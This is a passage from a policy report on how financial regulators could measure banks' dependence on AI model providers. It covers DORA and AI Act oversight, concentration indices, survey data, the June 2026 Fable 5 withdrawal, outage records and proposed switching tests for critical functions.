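Neither set of thresholds will catch every supplier that causes disruption. When the EU published its first list of 19 suppliers, the trade publication A-Team Insight called disruptive incidents at unlisted providers a "more telling story".

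### Where DORA and the AI Act overlap

DORA and the AI Act can both apply to the same product. Shelby argues that an AI system supporting a financial service is a form of ICT under DORA, so a bank must test it, report incidents and manage its supplier. The AI Act adds duties for the model's provider and, in some cases, for the company that builds or uses the system.

Responsibility for enforcement is more divided. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirm that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. Its AI Office also supervises many systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model. But CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists financial institutions among the exceptions, and a paper from the Council of the EU explains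 that national authorities remain competent in those cases. If the European Supervisory Authorities designated R, three kinds of authority could have a say in a bank's use of R's model: the AI Office for the model, a national authority for the bank's system and the Lead Overseer for R's reliability as a supplier.

Their decisions could conflict. Suppose the AI Office found that R's model could carry out serious cyberattacks and ordered R to restrict it within days. The Lead Overseer might already have recommended six months' notice before any change that affects banks. DORA requires financial supervisors to obtain the Lead Overseer's agreement before taking measures against a designated supplier, but the AI Office is not a financial supervisor. DORA also gives suppliers 15 days to comment on a draft oversight plan, which R could use to warn the Lead Overseer about effects on its customers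 outside finance, but that procedure is meant for yearly planning and would be of little use in an emergency.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which already has an observer on DORA's Oversight Forum, the committee that recommends which suppliers to designate. This formal link could be used to pass warnings between the AI Office and the Forum. But the seat belongs to the Commission as a whole, and it does not by itself give the AI Office access to the banks' registers.

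The European Central Bank issued an opinion on the amendments on its own initiative, as a banking supervisor. It asked for an explicit legal basis for banking supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act to exchange information, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. The request concerned AI systems in banks more than designation, but the AI Office would face the same problem if it wanted to know which banks relied on R.

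Under the recitals of the amending regulation, the authorities enforcing the AI Act and the Digital Services Act should coordinate their enforcement and exchange views regularly, but they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the EU adopted the same condition for DORA, R could block the use of its replies to the AI Office in a decision about its reliability. The financial authorities could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the Commission's list of upper-tier models with the registers. They need no one's consent to do so because the Commission has to publish the list. However, a register may name a vendor or a cloud company and leave out the model.

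The authorities have good reason to combine what they know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study that Microsoft helped to fund, points out that a developer knows its model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while users understand their own work but may not know about faults further up the supply chain. The AI Office hears mostly from developers and the financial authorities hear mostly from users, so each is likely to miss what its sources don't know.

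ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, objects that its members must carry out overlapping assessments under the AI Act, DORA and data protection law. It wants one modular assessment that a bank can reuse. This would reduce paperwork for banks, and it could also help supervisors if banks had to state the underlying model and the function it supports on the common form. Supervisors could then apply separate tests to the same facts without asking each bank twice.

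## How dependence can be measured and what the counts show

A developer can estimate from its own records how much computation it used to train a model, but no one holds similar records of how much firms depend on that model. To measure this, a regulator would have to ask thousands of banks, insurers and other firms what work they would lose if the model failed. Many could not answer because they don't know which model their software uses. Most published figures on AI in finance are useful but don't measure dependence. They cover what is easier to count, such as how many firms use AI or how many of their systems come from outside suppliers.

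### What the Financial Stability Board proposes to count

In its October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board added a fourth factor, systemic relevance, to criticality, concentration and substitutability. A dependence is systemically relevant if the failure of a provider's critical services could affect many financial firms or the wider system. Systemic relevance is determined by the other three factors and by how quickly the provider could restore its service. The Board suggests indicators that an authority could collect, but sets no formula or cut-off for any of the four factors.

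| What the authority wants to know | Some of the Board's indicators | How the indicators could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties implement; share that use pre-trained models; share of vendors' software that relies on AI | A trivial application counts as much as a vital one |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical third-party applications; AI services listed in banks' recovery plans | Firms usually judge for themselves what is critical |
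| Concentration | Number of critical services that rely on one provider or on closely connected providers; providers' market shares | Several vendors may use the same model |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of rival services; estimated time and cost of switching; number of competing providers | A rival may be good in general but unsuited to a bank's task |
| Systemic relevance | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use third-party AI; share of the sector's assets that such firms hold | A firm's assets may not reflect its role in payments or trading |

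The indicators of systemic relevance resemble the measures in DORA's numerical screen. The share of vendors' software that relies on AI relates most closely to indirect dependence, and it is probably among the hardest to collect because the bank reporting it did not build the software.

The Board suggests assessing substitutability with public leaderboards, which rank models by performance, and providers' price lists. These are easy to consult, but they would not show whether a bank's screening software, with its own instructions and cut-offs, would work as well on the next-ranked model.

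Outages provide another kind of evidence about dependence. The Board cites a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the volatility of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Their method uses what people did when the model was unavailable, so it works even if nobody knows how much they rely on it. A supervisor could similarly record which bank services slow down or stop when a large provider goes offline. But a bank that copes with a one-hour outage might not cope with a week-long one.

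### What authorities collect now

The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption. They most often asked firms how many AI applications the firms used and how far third parties had developed them. Only a few authorities tried to assess criticality, and they tended to rely on firms' own ratings. Several judged concentration by which providers firms used most often. The Board found little evidence that authorities were studying substitutability in depth.

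Authorities therefore know most about how widely firms use AI and least about whether firms could replace it. This is partly because of how they collect data. Most collections are voluntary, and surveys generally go to financial firms rather than AI providers. Fewer than half the respondents collected data annually, and none more often. An authority that surveyed banks each April would not learn of the FIS agent's launch, or of its opening to all US banks, until the following year.

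Inconsistent definitions make the results harder to compare. Suppose two banks buy access to the same outside model and adapt it in the same way. The Financial Stability Board learned from its members that one bank may report the adapted model as third-party and the other as "internally developed". A count of third-party systems would then omit the second bank's dependence on the outside model.

The authorities that the Board interviewed shared the Bank of England's preference for rules that apply to all technology alike. Under such rules, an incident report on a failed payment system might not mention that an AI model caused the failure. Some of the authorities told the Board they were reviewing whether they needed to collect data specifically on AI.

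### Two measures of concentration

A regulator that knows each provider's share of some activity can summarise the shares in two common ways. The three-firm share adds the shares of the three largest providers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index squares every provider's percentage share and adds the results, which gives large providers much more weight than small ones. A market with one provider scores 100², or 10,000. A market with two equal providers scores 5,000, and one with ten equal providers scores 1,000.

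Suppose a country has five banks, and each uses AI for the same critical function, the screening of payments.

| Bank | Share of bank assets | Supplier on record | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 40% | Provider A | A |
| Bank 2 | 25% | A software vendor | A |
| Bank 3 | 15% | Provider B | B |
| Bank 4 | 12% | Provider C | C |
| Bank 5 | 8% | Provider B | B |

If the regulator knows only the suppliers on record, it gives A 40%, the vendor 25%, B 23% and C 12%. The three-firm share is 88%, and the index is:

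40² + 25² + 23² + 12² = 1,600 + 625 + 529 + 144 = 2,898

The regulator then discovers that the vendor's product runs on A. Bank 2's assets now count towards A, whose share rises to 65%:

65² + 23² + 12² = 4,225 + 529 + 144 = 4,898

The index has risen by 2,000 although no bank has changed its supplier. The market is almost as concentrated as one with two equal providers. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two pounds of bank assets, picked at random, rely on the same provider. The regulator would have put that chance at 29% before the discovery and 49% after it.

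The three-firm share rises to 100%, but it would be 100% in any market with only three providers, even if they split it equally. The index would distinguish the two cases, because three equal providers would score about 3,333.

The choice of what to count also affects which supplier appears largest. B is the largest supplier on record by number of banks, with two customers out of five, while A has one. An authority that judged concentration by the most frequently used provider, as several in the Board's survey did, would look at B first.

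Both measures describe a whole market, so neither can show which provider to designate. A regulator needs a figure for each provider to decide that, and provider A's 65% is only a starting point because it measures use rather than dependence.

### From use to dependence

Suppose Bank 3 is the only one of the five with a tested backup that can screen all its payments without B. If B failed, Bank 3 would carry on and only Bank 5 would have to stop. The share of assets for which B is hard to replace is therefore 8%, not 23%. A regulator with a 10% threshold would designate B only if it used the larger figure. For A, the hard-to-replace share remains 65% because neither of its customers has a backup.

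The regulator would also need to know which model the backup runs on. If Bank 3 had bought the backup from another vendor whose product also used B, the backup would fail along with the main system, and B's share would go back to 23%.

The concentration index can also be high when few banks use the technology. If Bank 4 used C and the other four banks still relied on older software, C would have the entire market for AI screening and the index would be 10,000, but a failure at C would affect only 12% of bank assets. A regulator should therefore calculate shares as a percentage of all banks' assets, including those of banks that don't use AI.

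Assets may be the wrong weight for the function in question. If Bank 4 handled half the country's payments on behalf of smaller firms, a failure at C would disrupt that half. For payment screening, the volume or value of payments would be a better weight, although an authority would then need a different weight for each function it studied.

Market shares cannot measure dependence when a product uses more than one model. Suppose Bank 2's vendor sends each doubtful payment to A and then has C check the answer, and the product needs both. Bank 2 would have to stop if either provider failed, so its 25% counts towards each. A then has 65%, C has 37% and B has 23%, which adds up to 125%. If the product could run on either A or C alone, Bank 2 would keep going when one failed, and its 25% would count towards neither provider's hard-to-replace share.

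A more reliable method is to estimate, for each provider, how much critical work would stop if that provider failed. The estimates do not have to add up to 100%, and the method also works for other layers of the supply chain. In the original example, if A and C both ran only on the same cloud company's computers, a failure at that company would stop screening at banks with 77% of assets.

### What the UK surveys show

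The Bank of England and the FCA run some of the most detailed public surveys of AI in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of their third survey, which received responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. The regulators asked each firm to list its top three outside providers of cloud services, of models and of data. The three most commonly named model providers accounted for 44% of all mentions of model providers, up from 18% in 2022. The equivalent share in 2024 was 73% for cloud services and 33% for data.

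The rise from 18% to 44% is good evidence that firms were converging on fewer model providers, but much weaker evidence of how many firms used each one. If 100 firms had each named three providers, a 44% share for the top three would mean 132 of 300 mentions, or an average of 44 firms each. If each firm had named only one provider, the same share would mean 44 of 100 mentions, or about 15 firms each.

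The figure is also consistent with a wide range of values for the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The index would be about 650 with three equal leaders and many tiny rivals, but about 1,900 if one provider had nearly all of the 44%.

Some of these companies may not have been providers of general-purpose models. Gradient boosting, an older technique that combines many simple decision trees, was the most common type of model in the Bank of England's 2024 results, with 32% of uses. Foundation models, the large pre-trained models that other companies adapt, made up 17%.

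The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, is the regulators' fourth survey. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the survey drew 196 responses, 105 of them to the full questionnaire. Third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those firms rated highly material, up from 35%.

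In the 2026 survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships for cloud and computing services. This figure is comparable with the 73% for cloud in 2024, not the 44% for models. Neither DIGIT nor Wraight reports a new share for model providers. The 44% probably doesn't describe the present market well, because most systems in the 2024 survey were not generative AI, which made up 56% of all reported systems by 2026.

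Other results make the increase to 53% harder to interpret as growing dependence. Wraight reports that high-materiality systems fell from 16% of all systems to 7%, although their number rose. Multiplying these percentages by the third-party share for each year shows that high-materiality systems from third parties fell from 5.6% of all systems in 2024 to 3.7% in 2026. Firms seem to have added many less important systems, which would be consistent with the spread of drafting and coding assistants.

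The number of highly material third-party systems must have grown by more than half, since third parties had a larger share of a larger total. But about two-thirds more firms responded, so the average firm may not have had more of these systems than before.

Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, so they also strongly influence the totals. Relabelling one in seven of their systems from "internal" to "third-party" would by itself account for the rise in the overall third-party share from 33% to 39%. There is no evidence that they did this, but the inconsistent labels that the Financial Stability Board found make it possible.

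Materiality, as regulators defined it in the 2024 survey, overlaps with criticality but does not measure how much a firm needs a system in order to operate. They defined it by the system's impact, including the number of customers it affected, its importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. A model that sets home insurance prices could be highly material because a mistake in it would be expensive, but if it went offline for a day, the insurer might use the previous day's prices. A modest program that releases payments might have less influence on decisions, yet a bank could not operate without it.

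The firms that responded were not a random sample. All firms were encouraged to take part, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), a notice from the law firm Burges Salmon shortly before the survey closed on 31 July. Firms with large AI programmes may have been keener to answer. Even with a random sample of 105 firms, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The regulators warned that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons with earlier years, and they presented the results as evidence about the participating firms, not as a comprehensive assessment.

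Asking banks how much they depend on a shared model may not be reliable, because many don't know their third-party AI systems well. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of these systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Wraight reports that 40% rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now and 63% expected to do so within one to three years, but these figures are opinions about risk from firms that may not know which model they use.

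In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee took a firmer view than it had in the spring. According to the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the growing capabilities of AI are deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". This judgement indicates the direction of the risk but does not provide the missing estimate of how much critical work would stop if one model provider failed.

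### Why widespread use is not dependence

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives global figures for individual model providers. It draws on 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other regulators. Among the fintechs and traditional institutions combined, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's.

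A firm can use several providers, so these percentages are not market shares. The four add up to 183%, so the average respondent used about 1.8 of the four providers. At least 33% of firms used both OpenAI and Google, since 76% and 57% add up to 133%. If a regulator treated the four figures as market shares and summed their squares, the index would be 10,475, which is above its maximum.

The 76% figure also doesn't show how many firms would lose a critical function if OpenAI went offline. One firm might use OpenAI's model to draft emails and Google's to screen payments. Another might send the same work to both and be able to rely on either. A third might use only OpenAI but have enough trained staff to take over the work. All three would count toward the 76%, but none would lose a critical function. The share of respondents that directly depend on OpenAI could therefore be anywhere from zero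 to 76%.

The Centre's other results suggest the true figure is well below the upper limit. Of industry respondents, 63% had internal workflows built on external foundation models. If the same firms answered both questions, at least 13% of respondents used OpenAI without building any external model into an internal workflow. They may have given their staff a chat assistant, for example. The most common uses of AI were also internal, such as process automation and software engineering, though an internal process can still be critical.

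The figures no longer set even an upper limit once indirect dependence is included, because the person who fills in the questionnaire at a bank that uses FIS's agent may not think of the bank as an Anthropic customer. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also surveyed vendors, and 33% of them, roughly 48 companies, used Anthropic's models. Each might supply one bank or a thousand, so nobody can add this indirect use to the figures for direct use without the vendors' customer lists.

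The survey also weights every organisation equally. More than half of the industry respondents were fintechs, and 53% of the industry group spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. A start-up that spends a few hundred dollars a month on OpenAI's API counts as much as a bank that clears a large share of a country's payments. The survey is good evidence of which providers are popular among the firms that took part, but a regulator could not use it to estimate the share of financial assets at risk.

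In the survey, 43% of regulators were worried about concentration, compared with 28% of industry respondents. This may be because each firm sees mainly its own choice of supplier, but we cannot conclude from the difference which group is right.

### What a register would have to record

A compulsory register, like the one DORA requires for technology contracts, could fill many of these gaps because firms could not opt out. But a list of contracts is a poor guide to which AI models firms use. The Financial Stability Board points out that firms often use pre-trained models without any formal contract. A bank that downloads an open-weight model, for example, may have no agreement with its developer beyond a public licence. Where a contract does exist, it may name only a vendor or a cloud company.

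The calculations in the five-bank example would require a register entry for each critical function that relies on a model. Bank 2's entry might look like this.

| What to record | Bank 2's entry | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Payment screening, which can stop for at most two hours | To exclude uses that can wait |
| Supply route | A vendor's product, which reaches A through a cloud service | To count Bank 2 towards A and the cloud company as well as the vendor |
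| Model and version | A's mid-sized model, March version | To find every bank that a fault in this version would affect |
| Control over changes | The vendor chooses the version, but A can retire it | To see who could change the bank's results without its consent |
| Role of the model | The product cannot handle doubtful payments without it | To separate essential components from optional ones |
| Fallback | Older matching software and human reviewers, with 30% of normal capacity | To estimate how much work would stop |
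| Last test | One hour, 14 months ago | To judge whether to believe the line above |

The version matters because different failures affect different groups of customers. Suppose Bank 1 uses the September version of A's model and Bank 2 uses the March version. If A's whole service went offline, banks with 65% of assets would lose it. If only the March version had a fault, it would affect only Bank 2, which has 25%. A register that recorded only the provider's name would give 65% in both cases. The register should also record whether updates are automatic, because a bank that always receives the newest version may not be using the one it tested.

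For a partial fallback, the register should record the share of work it can handle. Bank 2 can process 30% of its payments without A, so 70% would stop. If the regulator multiplies that 70% by Bank 2's 25% share of assets, the bank adds 17.5 percentage points to A's hard-to-replace share instead of 25. With Bank 1's 40%, the total is 57.5%. The calculation assumes that Bank 2 can process its most urgent payments first and that its reviewers are available, so the register should also include the date and length of the last test.

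Banks could not complete such an entry on their own. Bank 2 knows what the function is and how long the bank can go without it, but the vendor knows which model the product uses. Provider A knows that the vendor has an account but may not know that a bank depends on that account. The vendor is therefore the most useful source for the link between the bank and the model. If a vendor with a thousand bank customers reported its model to the authority once, those banks would not each have to ask. Vendors may regard their choice of model as a trade secret, but supervisors already handle confidential information and could use the answer without publishing it.

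Keeping the register current would be harder. A vendor might change models several times between yearly reports, or send simple cases to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. A duty to report every change for every product would create a lot of paperwork about systems that hardly matter. It would be more sensible to require prompt updates only when the provider or fallback for a critical function changes. Vendors could record version changes in their own logs, which a supervisor could request after a fault.

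Simple questions would also improve the answers. One authority told the Financial Stability Board that its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because the questions were easy, especially for firms with little to report. An authority that cannot introduce a full register could start by asking each bank which critical functions would stop within a day if an AI model became unavailable, which model that is, and when the bank last did the work without it. If a bank doesn't know, its reply would still be useful because the supervisor would learn where to look next.

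Supervisors could then use real outages to check the register. When A's service fails, they could compare the banks that report disruption with the banks whose entries name A. If a bank with no such entry has to stop screening payments, its software has an unrecorded link to A.

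## Whether users can switch when a model fails or is withdrawn

A register can record that a bank has a fallback, but not whether the fallback would work in time. People who build on language models disagree about how hard it is to change providers. Some think it is easy because a developer can point the software at another provider's address. The commercial blog nocode.tech argues that platforms can simply swap in a rival model if they treat the model as "a replaceable component rather than a dependency".

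Others reply that changing the address is easier than the other steps in switching. Hudson (2026), who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, writes in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* that a bank must complete supplier checks, a security assessment, a data-handling agreement and access controls before it can test a new provider's model on its own data. Hudson adds that any fallback needs its own operational, security, legal and risk review. The bank must also adjust its instructions and cut-offs to the new model.

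A bank that has already approved and tested a second provider might switch in minutes. Without that preparation, the software change may still take minutes, but the approvals could take months.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5, a more powerful model, to a limited group. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off all users, including US citizens, whom the order did not cover.

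The government restored selected government organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after nearly 19 days. Customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds waited slightly longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, and many users had an obvious substitute. The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* reports that developers went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's earlier Opus models. The software company Cosmic automatically rerouted some customers' work to Opus 4.8 and left it there unless the customers switched back, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026).

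This is evidence that models are replaceable, but it comes from an easy case, because a customer who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 kept the same provider, contract and data terms. An order against Anthropic as a whole would have removed Opus 4.8 as well.

As far as is publicly known, nobody has measured how much the withdrawal harmed users. The nearest evidence is a difference in scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software repairs. The Next Web reports that Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%. If a team's own work resembled the test, Fable 5 would leave 197 of every 1,000 repairs for people to finish, and GPT-5.5 would leave 414. Switching to GPT-5.5 would therefore more than double the number of repairs left for people, although its score is only about a quarter lower.

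The substitute was also cheaper. At the prices The Next Web gives, a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $20 on Fable 5 and $11 on GPT-5.5. Switching was therefore likely to hurt these users through poorer work and more staff time rather than a larger bill.

Some users did complain of harm. Security specialists led by Alex Stamos objected in an open letter that the export order had taken "the best models away from defenders", according to the law firm Steptoe. Parts of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, also lost access to Mythos 5 that month, but the export order may not have been the cause. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, connects the loss with White House limits and a dispute over Anthropic's status as a supplier.

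The withdrawal is weak evidence about critical functions because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. The Next Web describes developers who were still evaluating it for production use. Gizmodo reports that even after Fable 5 returned, it accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers in data from the payments company Ramp, well behind Opus 4.8. If the government had withdrawn Opus 4.8 instead, many more customers would have had to replace a model that their products already relied on.

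Anthropic also added safeguards to Fable 5 before it returned, which sent some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 instead. Some routine coding tasks went to Opus 4.8 as well. Customers who switched back could not assume that their old test results still applied.

### How often AI services go down

Ordinary outages are much more common than withdrawals. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of failures at AI and cloud companies. Between January 2025 and October 2026, it records 709 disruptions at 17 model companies that affected developers' use of models and lasted from one to 24 hours. Anthropic had 303, totaling 838 hours (about 2.8 hours each on average), and OpenAI had 175, totaling 887 hours (about 5.1 hours each).

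If no two disruptions at the same company overlapped, each company had a disruption under way for between 5% and 6% of the period. A customer would have lost much less time, since many disruptions affect only one model or tool. But the average lengths are useful for setting a time limit for switching. A bank that can stop screening payments for at most two hours could not wait for a typical disruption to end, and a fallback that took a day to start would usually be ready only after the service had recovered.

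Outages show how a fallback might fail. In early February 2026, users in the United States filed more than 13,000 reports of trouble with ChatGPT on the website Downdetector, according to Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?*. Those reports don't measure how much work stopped. At the end of April, an overload in the system that checks logins kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A customer whose backup was another OpenAI model behind the same login could have lost both, even if the models were working.

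A model should usually be easier to replace than a cloud service, because a bank that only buys answers from a model has less to move. A bank that keeps its software and data in a cloud needs a second copy of both, already running elsewhere, to keep working through an outage like the one at Amazon Web Services in October 2025, which affected numerous financial firms.

That advantage disappears if the substitute runs on the cloud service that failed. Wu attributes 27% of the disruptions with a company-stated cause to a cloud service underneath the model, 20% to new software or settings and 19% to too much demand. These shares come from a small minority of incidents, because 95% of status reports give no cause.

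Wu also examined whether disruptions affected people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that records each program's release and trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%), and it was at 66% two days later. Programs that were already running kept trading as before.

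The ledger does not record which AI service a programmer uses, so Wu cannot see who switched. But if everyone had moved to a rival within minutes, releases should hardly have fallen. Many programmers may have decided that waiting was easier, since a new program can usually be a day late. The existence of a substitute therefore does not mean customers will use it. A regulator should also ask whether a firm uses AI to build a system or to run it, because building can often wait.

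### What ChatGPT outages did to trading

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) compares trading volume during major ChatGPT outages with its average level. The researchers found eight such outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. The outages came on different days and at different times, so ordinary trading patterns are unlikely to explain any difference in volume. The researchers also checked news reports for other services that had failed at the same time. The Financial Stability Board cited the study as an example of how academics can capture the effect of AI adoption on asset price volatility.

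Trading volume fell, but two articles from the researchers' own university give different figures for the drop. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at roughly 6%. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, a separate analysis of ChatGPT outages by He, found a 5.6% fall in trading by retail investors. That is close to the lower figure, but it can't show which figure is correct because it covers a different group of investors.

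Trading volume dropped only about half an hour into a ChatGPT outage, and it fell further for companies that had just released news. So investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information before they decided to trade, rather than to place orders.

None of this shows that a critical function stopped. At least 90% of normal trading continued, and an investor who delays a trade for two hours has not failed the way a bank does when it cannot send payments. The outages were also short and happened in 2023, before banks had AI agents working inside their systems. The effect today could be larger because more people use AI, or smaller because they have more competing models to switch to.

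Cheng favours the second possibility, at least for big institutions. He told Lee that the fear that one tool's outage could shut down a market is "unwarranted because competing tools are available". His argument is persuasive for an analyst with several chat assistants open, but less so for screening software that a bank has tested with only one model.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) studies a government withdrawal, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. It finds that the ban made financial analysts' forecasts less accurate, especially those of analysts whose earlier reports looked more like the work of AI users. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened. As in the trading study, the function became worse but did not stop.

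People may also keep some of what they learned from an AI tool, though a bank can rely on this only if it still employs them. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an assistant for several months still worked faster during its outages than they had before using it.

### Exit plans and automatic updates

In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, UK financial firms had a tested exit plan for only 35% of the cloud relationships they rated both highly critical and hard to replace. For the other 65%, they had an untested exit plan or none.

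The figure covers cloud providers, so the share for model providers could be higher or lower. A tested plan also may not help in an emergency. A bank might show that it could move to a new supplier in nine months, which would be fast enough if a contract expired but not if the service failed suddenly. DORA also requires exit plans for important services, but supervisors would need to know how long each plan takes before they could treat a supplier as replaceable.

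The survey also found that a quarter of 48 firms, or only about 12, always or usually accept vendors' updates to high-materiality systems automatically. An update can replace one model with another, so these firms may already be switching models without testing the new one first. Banning automatic updates would delay some security fixes. A bank could instead run its known cases through each new version, before the update if the vendor allows it and immediately afterwards if not. It would need the same cases to test a fallback.

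### The cost of a fallback as a gap in scores

Hudson proposes a way to estimate how much quality a bank would lose by switching, without first buying access to every rival. The method uses published test results for 288 models and converts them into scores for different areas of banking:

1. It assigns each of 452 public tests to one or more kinds of work, such as processing information or checking compliance with standards.
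2. It compares every pair of models that took the same test. The higher scorer wins and gains rating points from the loser. A win counts for more if the test still separates the best models and if many recent models have taken it.
3. It rescales the ratings for each kind of work so that the average model scores 50 and each 10 points is one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.
4. It averages the scores for the kinds of work that each area of banking involves.

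The second step uses the Elo system, best known from chess. A model's rating changes by 32 × *w* × (*S* − *E*), where *w* is the test's weight, *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *E* is the chance of winning implied by the two models' current ratings. If the models have equal ratings, *E* is 0.5, so the winner of a test with a weight of 0.5 gains 32 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 8 points. A model gains almost nothing for beating one with a much lower rating, because *E* is then close to 1.

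Switching to a fallback lowers performance by the gap in score between the bank's present model and the best model available from another provider. Hudson treats a gap of −2 as materially different from one of −10. If scores follow a bell curve, a bank's model that scores 66 is ahead of about 95% of all models. A substitute scoring 64 would be ahead of about 92%, while one scoring 56 would be ahead of only about 73%.

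A supervisor could use these gaps to find areas of banking where only one provider has a model with an acceptable score. That would be more informative than the general leaderboards the Financial Stability Board suggests using. Hudson also finds that models with published weights have narrowed the gap with private ones, which gives users more fallbacks.

But the gap is too crude a measure for deciding whether a bank can switch. Established models' scores typically move by up to two points as new results arrive, so a gap of −2 could disappear or double without any change in either model. The method also gives a model the same credit whether it beats its rival by 0.1 or 20 percentage points.

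Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Hudson's regulation and compliance area combines four kinds of work. If the current model scores 70 on all four and the substitute scores 74, 74, 74 and 58, both average 70 and the gap is zero, even though the substitute is 12 points worse at one kind of work, which might be compliance checking.

Hudson acknowledges that there are few public tests of compliance and financial-crime work, and that a score cannot replace a bank's own evaluation. The payments score is based on one kind of work, information processing. A bank could not tell from any score on this scale how many more false alarms its reviewers would face, or whether the substitute could handle the load.

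### A switching test for critical functions

A regulator could get better evidence by requiring banks to test a switch. Each bank would block its usual provider, run a critical function on the fallback and report what happened. The limits would have to differ between functions. For screening doubtful payments, they might look like this:

| What the test measures | Illustrative limit | How to carry it out |
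|---|---|---|
| Time | The fallback takes over within 30 minutes and clears the backlog within two more hours | The supervisor chooses the moment and gives no warning |
| Quality | The fallback misses at most one more match per 100 known matches and raises at most 25% more false alarms | The bank runs the same known cases through both systems |
| Capacity | All the fallbacks together can handle the work of every bank that would leave the failed provider, at the busiest hour | The regulator adds up the banks' needs and compares them with the capacity that suppliers have reserved |

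The time limit also determines how much fallback capacity each bank needs. If a bank receives 10,000 doubtful payments an hour, a 30-minute interruption leaves 5,000 waiting. A fallback that handled only 10,000 an hour would never clear that backlog. To clear it in two hours, the fallback must handle 12,500 an hour, a quarter more than the normal load.

Quality should be measured by missed matches and false alarms because the bank has to deal with the consequences of both. The set of known cases must be large, since with only 100 true matches, a single payment could decide whether a model passes or fails. Even a large set would not reveal an error that both models share and nobody has noticed.

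No bank can test alone whether other providers could handle many banks switching at once. If 20 banks of this size relied on one provider, and its rivals had room for 60,000 more cases an hour, any one bank would easily pass a switching test because it needs only 12,500. But if the provider failed, the 20 banks would need 250,000 between them, and the rivals could supply less than a quarter of that. The rush might also overload the rivals and disrupt their existing customers.

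Spare capacity should count only if a supplier has reserved it by contract, since otherwise customers outside finance could take it first. Banks that use different providers could share the cost of a single reserve, as long as only one provider failed at a time. Banks could also reduce the amount they need by using older matching software for the easier cases and keeping human reviewers for urgent payments.

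The regulator should run the test once with a single model blocked and once with everything from its provider blocked. In June 2026, switching to Opus 4.8 would have helped a bank pass the first version but not the second. The length of the test also matters, because staff working overtime can cover an afternoon's outage but probably not a 19-day withdrawal. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a small study in which knowledge workers kept diaries through four days without language models. A bank could run its manual fallback for four days too, using copies of past payments so that a failure would not delay real ones.

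The results would also give firmer evidence for DORA's condition on replacement, which counts firms that have no alternative supplier with enough capacity or would find it "highly difficult" to move. Supervisors could count any bank that failed the test, whether on time or quality, as finding it highly difficult to move. In the example, the rivals could take on only four of the 20 banks at the required speed, so supervisors should count the other 16 as having no alternative with enough capacity, even though each passed when tested alone.

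## Whether models from different providers fail together

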